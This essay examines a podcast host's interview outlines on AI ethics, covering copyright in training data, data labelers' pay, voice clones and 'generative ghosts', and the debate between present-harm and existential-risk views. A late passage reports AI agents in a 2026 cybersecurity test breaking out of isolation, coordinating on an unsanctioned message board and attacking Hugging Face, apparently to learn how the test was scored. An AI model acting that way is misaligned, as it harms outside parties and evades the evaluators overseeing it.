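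Andrey Kurenkov, not Bashir, interviewed Attard-Frost, and the episode came out in January 2023, eight months after they recorded it. The short outline has one entry on AI governance and one on Canada's AI strategy but none on business practices, though the notes link to the review. Attard-Frost later took up a research chair at the University of Alberta and has discussed Canada's newer strategy on Future Skills Centre's *Season 6*, emphasizing public trust and social research.

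### Training on other people's work

Three months after Thompson's interview, *The Atlantic* agreed to license its articles to OpenAI. In February 2025, *The Atlantic* joined other publishers in suing Cohere, another AI company, for using their articles without permission. A publisher can consistently do both if it objects to the lack of payment and permission but not to AI training itself.

US law hasn't settled whether AI companies need that permission. In June 2025 two federal judges in California found that AI companies' training was fair use, an exception that allows some copying without permission, though one said such copying will often be illegal. On September 29, 2026, an appeals court ruled that ROSS Intelligence's use of summaries from the legal database Westlaw to train a rival search tool was not fair use, but distinguished that tool from generative AI. Anthropic settled separate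 claims over pirated books for $1.5 billion, according to The Rio Times' *Where US Courts Stand on AI Training* (November 2026). The combined suits by authors and news publishers against OpenAI and Microsoft were still pending that month, as Authors Alliance noted in *The Big Amici Party in the OpenAI Copyright Infringement Litigation* (November 2026).

A win for copyright owners wouldn't necessarily help the people who made the work. A staff writer's employer usually owns the articles, so the employer would collect the license fee. And because copyright doesn't protect style, the illustrator might be paid for the copying of her drawings but still be unable to stop the magazine from generating covers in her style.

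Bashir's outlines for the Doshi, Fong and Thompson episodes don't list copyright or permission. The subject may have come up anyway, but its absence from the outlines is surprising for three conversations about creative work and AI, especially since *The New York Times* had sued OpenAI less than two months before Thompson's episode.

### The people who label the data

Other people make training data on purpose. Kate Park, who spoke to Bashir in March 2024, was director of product at Scale AI, which organizes this work for AI companies. She had earlier worked on Tesla's "data engine," a cycle of training a model, finding situations it handles badly, collecting more examples of them, having people label those examples, and retraining the model. For a self-driving car, a labeler might outline every cyclist in a video.

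Labelers for chatbots write and compare answers. OpenAI explained the method in a 2022 paper on InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT and one of the topics in Park's outline. About 40 contractors, whom OpenAI found through Upwork and Scale AI, wrote sample answers and ranked answers from the model. OpenAI trained a second model to predict their rankings, then adjusted the first to produce answers that the second would score highly. People preferred the resulting model to one more than 100 times its size that hadn't gone through this process. The contractors whose judgments shaped the model agreed with each other only about 73% of the time, and OpenAI had chosen them partly for how well they agreed with its own researchers.

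The outline of Park's interview lists nearly three minutes on tests for potential labelers and about as long on "Expert AI trainers," but nothing on pay or working conditions. *The Washington Post* had already reported complaints about pay at Remotasks, Scale's labeling platform, in August 2023. Of the 36 current and former workers it interviewed in the Philippines, all but two said the platform had delayed, reduced or canceled payments for finished work. Scale said payment problems were rare. Remotasks also abruptly stopped operating in Kenya and several other countries in the month of Park's interview.

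Unlike the illustrator, labelers agreed to do the work. But if their pay is cut after they accept a task, they haven't agreed to the lower amount, and those with few other ways to earn money are in a poor position to argue. Asking whether people consented to the use of their data can easily miss this problem, because labelers did consent.

### Voice clones and generative ghosts

For his 2024 podcast *Shell Game*, the journalist Evan Ratliff made an AI copy of his own voice, connected it to a chatbot and a phone line, and had it talk to customer service workers, scammers, a therapist and people he knew. He came on Bashir's show that September. Bashir's list of topics for the episode shows three minutes on what is acceptable when using voice agents, followed by a minute and a half on "Impacts on other people."

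Ratliff could consent to the use of his voice, but the people who answered the phone hadn't agreed to talk to a machine. A customer service worker loses a few minutes, but a friend who confides in what sounds like Ratliff has told a secret to software, and perhaps to the companies that run it. Telling people at the start of the call would have solved most of the problem but spoiled much of the experiment. Undercover journalists face the same trade-off, and their usual defense is that the public learns something it couldn't learn otherwise. Someone who sends a clone to dull meetings to save time can't use that defense.

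Consent gets harder when the person represented is dead. In their 2024 paper "Generative Ghosts," Meredith Ringel Morris and Jed Brubaker coined the term for AI agents that represent a dead person and can produce new material instead of only replaying what the person left behind. They call the equivalent for a living person a generative clone. They distinguish ghosts that people set up for themselves from ghosts that others make of them, and ghosts that speak as the dead person from ghosts that speak about them. Bashir's outline for his September 2024 episode with Morris lists about 17 minutes on the subject, including two and a half on consent. The word "consent" does not appear in his outlines for the episodes with Doshi, Fong, Thompson, Park or Ratliff.

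Suppose a retired teacher, Marta, learns that she is dying. She records 40 hours of interviews, gives a company her emails and signs a form that lets her daughter talk to a ghost that speaks in Marta's voice. Her consent is about as strong as consent can be, since she chose the project, supplied the material and named the user.

But the emails include 20 years of messages from Marta's sister, who hasn't agreed to anything. The ghost might repeat what the sister wrote about her divorce. The company could leave out other people's messages, but Marta's replies would still reveal much of what was in them.

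The daughter then asks whether she should sell the family house. Marta never said, so the ghost makes up an answer in Marta's voice, and the daughter may treat it as a last wish. Marta agreed to a machine that would speak for her, but she couldn't have agreed to this advice, because it didn't exist until after her death. A ghost that spoke about Marta instead of as her could say that she loved the house and never mentioned selling it, which would be less comforting but more honest.

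Five years later, the company wants to move the ghost to a new model that can send emails and spend money. Unlike a living person with a clone, Marta can't look at the new version and refuse, so her form should have named someone to decide for her, listed what the ghost may never do and perhaps set a date for switching it off. But the person she names may be the one who most wants to keep the ghost running.

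Even if Marta had signed nothing, her daughter could have made a ghost of her from old text messages. Eugenia Kuyda did something similar after her friend Roman Mazurenko died in 2015, building a chatbot from messages he had sent to her and other friends. Some people who knew him found it comforting and others disturbing. A California law of September 2024 requires permission from a dead performer's estate before anyone uses a digital replica of that performer in a film or recording. The law was written with actors and singers in mind, and it leaves the choice to the heirs, which in Marta's case would mean her daughter.

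## Present harms, existential risk and Bashir's own framing

An illustrator who has lost commissions to an image generator may object when told that the real danger is human extinction. Bashir included a version of this objection in the outline for his May 2024 interview with the philosopher Seth Lazar, as the question of whether work on AI's future harms takes resources away from work on its current ones.

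### Whether the two kinds of work compete

Lazar had published part of an answer a year earlier. In May 2023 hundreds of researchers and executives, including the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, signed a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. Lazar, Jeremy Howard and Arvind Narayanan replied with the essay *Is Avoiding Extinction from AI Really an Urgent Priority?* (2023). They argued that the greatest dangers come from the people who control a technology, and that institutions able to deal with AI's current harms would also leave society better prepared for new ones.

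Suppose a government sets up an office to investigate software that wrongly cuts off welfare payments. The office hires engineers and gains the power to demand records from companies. If an AI agent later breaks into a hospital's computers, the office already has the staff and authority to find out why.

David Thorstad, whom Bashir interviewed three weeks before Lazar, thinks work on extinction risk does compete with work on other AI dangers for grants. In October 2025 he told the podcaster Jacob Haimes, in *Against 'The Singularity' w/ Dr. David Thorstad*, that people worried about extinction had taken over the term "AI safety", which made it harder to fund work on other dangers, such as military uses of AI. Haimes put all spending on AI safety in 2024 at about $180 million, against $150 billion of private investment in AI. On those figures, a small levy on the industry could pay for many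 audits of hiring software without taking money from safety research. Charitable donors have far less money, so Thorstad's argument is stronger for them, while Lazar's is stronger for laws and public institutions.

Bashir also set aside nearly 14 minutes of Lazar's episode for catastrophic risk and arguments about superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any person. The unattributed remark at the top of the notes, about people who are "just over-generalizing from your current experience of technology," probably belongs to that discussion. Lazar presumably doesn't object to the remark, since his research group, MINT Lab, repeated it in its announcement, *Seth on the The Gradient Podcast*. The warning applies to skeptics as much as to people who fear superintelligence. Someone who had only seen chess programs might conclude that any intelligent machine pursues one fixed goal, while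 someone who had only seen early chatbots might conclude that machines just imitate and never pursue anything.

The next segment, on "feasibility horizons", lasts almost 13 minutes. The notes don't define the term, but it seems to mean the limit of what people could build with technology they can already foresee in some detail. Lazar's *Frontier AI Ethics* (2024) takes that approach, concentrating on the next five to ten years rather than on the familiar faults of existing systems or on distant superintelligence. It focuses especially on agents, which use a language model to plan and carry out tasks. That was a good choice, since agents were in wide use by 2026. But what people can foresee changes over time, and someone who waits until a danger is clearly feasible may have little time to prepare for it.

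Lazar objects to narrowly technical solutions most clearly in *AI Safety on Whose Terms?* (2023), which he wrote with Alondra Nelson, a former head of the White House science office. Even a perfect method for making AI do what its operators want would not determine who those operators are. A secret police force, for example, would find a fully obedient model very useful. Lazar and Nelson argue that technologists shouldn't decide alone which risks count and which values a safe system should follow.

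### Thorstad's case against the singularity

Thorstad questions the size of the danger. In *Against the singularity hypothesis* (Thorstad, 2024), he attacks the hypothesis that AI systems will improve themselves, each version building a better one faster than the last, until they are orders of magnitude more intelligent than the average human. Bashir's outline includes the philosopher David Chalmers's "proportionality argument" for this hypothesis. If a system 10% more intelligent than its designers can design a successor 10% more intelligent than itself, and so on, 50 rounds produce a system about 117 times as intelligent as the first designers, assuming such a ratio is meaningful.

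This result depends on each gain staying at 10%. If each gain is instead nine-tenths of the one before, so that 10% is followed by 9% and then 8.1%, intelligence keeps growing but never reaches three times its starting level. Thorstad thinks diminishing returns are likely because researchers tend to find the easy ideas first. The Global Priorities Institute's *Summary* of his paper gives the example of computer chips, whose capacity doubled roughly every two years between 1971 and 2014 while the productivity of the research behind them fell about eighteenfold.

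He also points to physical limits and bottlenecks. If writing code takes half of a researcher's time and AI makes it instant, research only gets twice as fast, because the other half takes as long as before.

The chip figures can also support the other side. Chips kept improving because the industry added enough researchers and funding to offset the falling returns. Training new engineers takes years, but a company can make as many copies of an AI researcher as it can afford to run. Whether progress accelerates therefore depends on how quickly the number of researchers grows as well as how quickly the problems get harder.

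*Rebooting the Singularity* defends the singularity hypothesis against recent philosophical critics, but the version it defends, a period of rapid progress once AI can contribute to AI research, is weaker than the one Thorstad attacks. Thorstad complained to Haimes that people who speak of a "weak" singularity are backing away from what its supporters used to say. That's a fair complaint about the history of the argument, but a weak singularity could still be dangerous, because a system doesn't have to be a thousand times smarter than people to break into a power station.

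### What it is worth to reduce the risk

Longtermists often reply that even a small chance of extinction matters enormously because so many people may live in the future. The philosopher Nick Bostrom estimated in 2013 that Earth alone could support 10 million billion more lives, and concluded that cutting the risk of extinction by one-millionth of one percentage point would be worth at least 100 million lives.

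*Three mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk* (Thorstad, 2023) argues that the calculation is misleading because humanity has to survive every century, not just this one. For humanity to have even that tiny chance of lasting the billion years in Bostrom's example, the risk per century would have to fall to around two in a million, whereas many longtermists put this century's risk at 15–20%.

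If existential risk is 20% per century, the chance of surviving ten centuries is 0.8¹⁰, or about 10.7%. Halving the risk in the first century, with no change afterward, raises that chance only to 0.9 × 0.8⁹, or about 12.1%.

The standard reply is the "time of perils" view, which holds that humanity is in an unusually dangerous period and that, if it survives, risk will fall from 20% to a very low level and stay there. The table shows how many more centuries humanity could expect on average, depending on what happens to risk after this century.

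| Risk in each later century | Expected centuries if risk now is 20% | Expected centuries if risk now is 10% | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 4 | 4.5 | 0.5 |
| 1% | 80 | 90 | 10 |
| 0.01% | 8,000 | 9,000 | 1,000 |

The same effort is worth 2,000 times as much in the last row as in the first. A longtermist who gives the last row only a 1% chance, and otherwise expects risk to stay at 20%, should still expect a gain of about ten and a half centuries. *Contra Thorstad on the Mathematics of Existential Risks* cites an estimate that the future could hold 10<sup>52</sup> people, and a critic would have to lower a number that large by many orders of magnitude before the argument failed.

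Thorstad responds by asking why risk should fall so far. He told Haimes that the most popular explanation is that superintelligent AI will protect humanity from every other threat, which again relies on the singularity. He also discussed the worry that tiny chances of enormous benefits can outweigh any certain good, but admitted that it is hard to find a decision theory that avoids this without creating other problems.

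*Existential risk pessimism and the time of perils* (Thorstad, 2022) works out an odd consequence of the first row at length. If extinction risk is high and stays high, preventing one catastrophe gains less, because humanity probably won't last long whatever anyone does. Yet people who want others to care about extinction usually argue that the risk is high.

This can change which projects deserve money. Piers Millett and Andrew Snyder-Beattie had estimated that spending $250 billion to cut the risk of biological catastrophe by 1% would save a year of life for between 12.5 cents and $5, on the most favorable of their three models. Thorstad added a 20% risk per century from all causes and assumed that the spending would help only in this century. That raised the price to between $250 and $1,000, compared with about $100 for the best global health charities. But if the total risk is only 1%,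 the price is $50 or less, which makes the biosecurity project cheaper than the charities.

His other correction is to the number of future people. The philosopher William MacAskill has imagined 50 million billion, but demographic models in which birth rates stay low give only 20 to 30 billion. The lower figure would greatly weaken the case for longtermism, but it depends on predicting how many children people will want centuries from now.

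"Mistakes" is too strong a word for some of this, since much of the disagreement is about facts nobody knows. Thorstad's arithmetic is right, and it shows how heavily longtermism depends on the time of perils hypothesis. But it doesn't show that preventing extinction is a poor use of money, since fifty years of life for ten billion people is still 500 billion years.

Bashir's August 2024 notes link to *The Weight of Forever*, which they describe as Pete Wolfendale's critique of MacAskill's book *What We Owe the Future*. They also list "our rich deontological language and longtermism's limits." Deontological language is the vocabulary of duties, rights and promises. A parent who spends a child's college fund on preventing asteroid strikes may increase the expected amount of good in the universe and still have wronged the child, and it is hard to explain how with a theory that only adds up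 good outcomes. Another entry concerns the "opacity of desire". If people often don't know what they want, they are poorly placed to decide what would make life good for people a million years from now. The notes don't show how Wolfendale developed either point.

### Dalrymple's search for guarantees

When Bashir interviewed Davidad Dalrymple in September 2024, Dalrymple was running the Safeguarded AI program at the British agency ARIA, where he has spent public money on the danger that Thorstad doubts. The outline lists several routes to disaster, including races between developers and the connections between the world's computers. An AI that could break into those computers might not need robots or an army to do harm, since banks, factories and power grids already run on software.

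Dalrymple and a group that included the prominent AI researchers Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell set out a response in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024). Testing shows only how a system behaves in the situations the testers thought of, so they want a mathematical proof that covers the rest.

Suppose a city wants an AI to operate the gates of a dam. Engineers write a mathematical model of the river, the reservoir and the gates, including how unsure they are about rainfall. They also write a safety rule, for example that the chance of water going over the top must stay below one in a million per year. The AI proposes a plan for running the gates, along with a proof that the plan satisfies the rule if the model is right. A much simpler program checks the proof. The engineers don't need to understand or trust the AI, because a faulty proof fails the check.

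The weak point is the assumption that the model is right. A landslide the model leaves out can still flood the city. Bashir planned to spend more than six minutes on AI risk and inaccurate world models. The problem is worse for a chatbot that talks to millions of people, because nobody has a mathematical model of a lonely teenager or an agreed formula for harm.

The proofs have become much easier to produce. In October 2026, Anthropic described in *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* how its model Claude had written machine-checkable proofs of security properties for 123 software libraries. Verifying the core of one operating system had once taken 20 person-years. Dalrymple's approach now looks quite promising for software and well-understood machines, but people still have to decide what to prove.

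### The skeptics' arguments in 2026

AI has advanced faster than most people expected. In *AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (October 2026), Benjamin Todd scored 18 months of forecasts and found that superforecasters, people with strong records of prediction, were among the furthest off. Todd was more optimistic than most, but he predicted that models would score only 32% on FrontierMath, a hard mathematics test, by the end of the year. They reached 94% by September.

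This counts against anyone who had said such progress was impossible. Thorstad had been more careful, telling Haimes in 2025 that skeptics kept embarrassing themselves by naming things AI would never do, and declining to make forecasts of his own. But his argument about diminishing returns gave people a reason to expect slower progress, and a reader who relied on it would have underestimated the pace.

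AI also does a growing share of AI research, which is the first step in the story Thorstad doubts. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures* (August 2026), Chen Yueh-Han and colleagues had AI agents look for ways to reduce ten measurable faults, such as deception, in small models. The agents' best methods beat ideas from 28 experienced researchers. Judging research has proved harder to automate. In *TASTE* (August 2026), Baig, Joren and Benton asked models to choose between pairs of safety proposals. The best model agreed with experts 60% of the time, compared with an estimated 77% for humans. Judging research therefore looks like one of Thorstad's bottlenecks. His view is consistent with rapid progress while people still do part of the work, though that part is shrinking.

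Agents have also caused real damage. In July 2026 OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity test broke into Hugging Face, the company where Sasha Luccioni worked when Bashir interviewed her. The evaluation group METR found in its *Brief independent investigation* (August 2026) that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had communicated on an unsanctioned message board and about 700 had joined the attack. The attack seems mainly to have been an attempt to learn how the test was scored.

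The break-in was a present harm with a victim, and it was also the kind of behavior that people worried about existential risk had warned about for years. An investigator would need much the same access and skills whether she worried more about present harms or existential risk. The break-in is therefore better support than any of Lazar's 2023 examples for his claim that the two kinds of work can overlap. It doesn't show whether AI could kill everybody, and it doesn't affect Thorstad's arithmetic about later centuries.

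### What Bashir has said himself

Bashir's clearest joke on the subject is in his notes for Thorstad's episode, where he listed "why EA epistemics suck (ok, it's a little more nuanced than that)" among the topics discussed. EA is effective altruism, a movement that tries to do as much good as possible with limited money and has funded much of the work on existential risk. Its "epistemics" are how it forms beliefs. The outline also includes blog posts versus peer review and how groups reach agreement, so the joke may summarize Thorstad's opinion rather than Bashir's.

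The qualification was fair, at least to Thorstad. He complains that people send him forum posts and chat logs when he wants papers he can answer. He also told Haimes that effective altruists are unusually willing to listen to critics, and they have paid for some of his research.

Bashir's choice of favorite articles is better evidence. In November 2024 he and two colleagues listed five favorites from *The Gradient*, and a note beside *The Artificiality of Alignment* reads "I didn't mention this one in the episode, but it should be here." Bashir almost certainly wrote the note, because "I" refers to the podcast's host elsewhere in the post.

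In the article, published in 2023, the computer scientist Jessica Dai argues that public debate mixes up speculative catastrophes with harms that people already suffer, and that what companies call alignment research is poorly suited to either. The main technique at the time was to train a chatbot on people's ratings of its answers, as OpenAI did with InstructGPT. Dai argues that this mostly produces something customers will pay for. Making a chatbot polite improves the product, but it is hard to see how it would prevent extinction or help someone whom an algorithm has wrongly refused a loan.

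Dai is right about the incentives, but perhaps too quick to separate the product from the safety problem, since a company that can't get a chatbot to follow simple instructions is unlikely to control anything more powerful. The team's list also includes *Why transformative artificial intelligence is really, really hard to achieve*, another skeptical piece. Bashir seems to have some sympathy for people who doubt the grander claims about AI, though he may not accept everything in the articles he likes. The only direct statement about the future in these notes is his disclaimer for Nguyen's episode, and it commits him to very little.

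### Inevitability

Bashir has more often asked whether anyone can change the direction of technology at all, a question that bears on both sides of the dispute.

| Date | Guest | Entry in the outline | Approximate time |
|---|---|---|---|
| May 9, 2024 | Azeem Azhar | "Inevitability narratives" | 6 minutes |
| Aug 8, 2024 | Pete Wolfendale | "Technological determinism," and again under longtermism's view of history | 5 minutes |
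| Aug 15, 2024 | L. M. Sacasas | "Inevitability narratives and technological determinism, the 'Borg Complex'" | 10 minutes |
| Sep 12, 2024 | Meredith Ringel Morris | "Generative Ghosts and technological determinism" | 4 minutes |
| Nov 26, 2025 | Iason Gabriel | "Technological determinism, collective action problems" | 4 minutes |

Azhar's outline has an entry on "Moore's Law as social contract," which suggests that he doesn't see technological progress as inevitable, although as an investor who writes about fast-growing technologies he might seem the likeliest of the five to do so. Moore's law is the regular doubling of chip capacity. The prediction came true partly because chip companies and their suppliers treated it as a target, though people often cite it as proof that technology advances on its own schedule. For decades, each company invested on the assumption that the others would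 keep up.

Sacasas coined "Borg Complex," after the villains in *Star Trek*, for the habit of telling people that resistance to a technology is futile. The notes for his episode also list the effects of handing skills over to machines. That worry doesn't fit neatly under discrimination or extinction, because it applies even to a machine that works perfectly and harms nobody. Someone who always lets software write her condolence letters may become worse at consoling her friends, even if the letters improve. Bashir called Sacasas's work "some of the best writing on technology I've had the pleasure to read," which is warmer than anything he wrote about the other four.

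Five guests in 19 months is enough to show that Bashir cares about the question. People also tend to use the word "narratives" for stories they don't fully believe, so he probably doubts that AI's path is fixed. The outlines don't support any further conclusions.

Bashir's doubt that AI's path is inevitable doesn't put him on either side of the debate over present harms and existential risk. Someone who thinks the path is open can still fear extinction, and may have more reason to campaign against it. The pairing in Gabriel's outline helps explain why the path can look fixed even if it is open. Suppose three companies would all prefer to develop AI more slowly, but each expects the others to take its customers if it slows down alone. An engineer at any of them could honestly say that nothing will stop the technology, although a law that applied to all three might slow it within a year.
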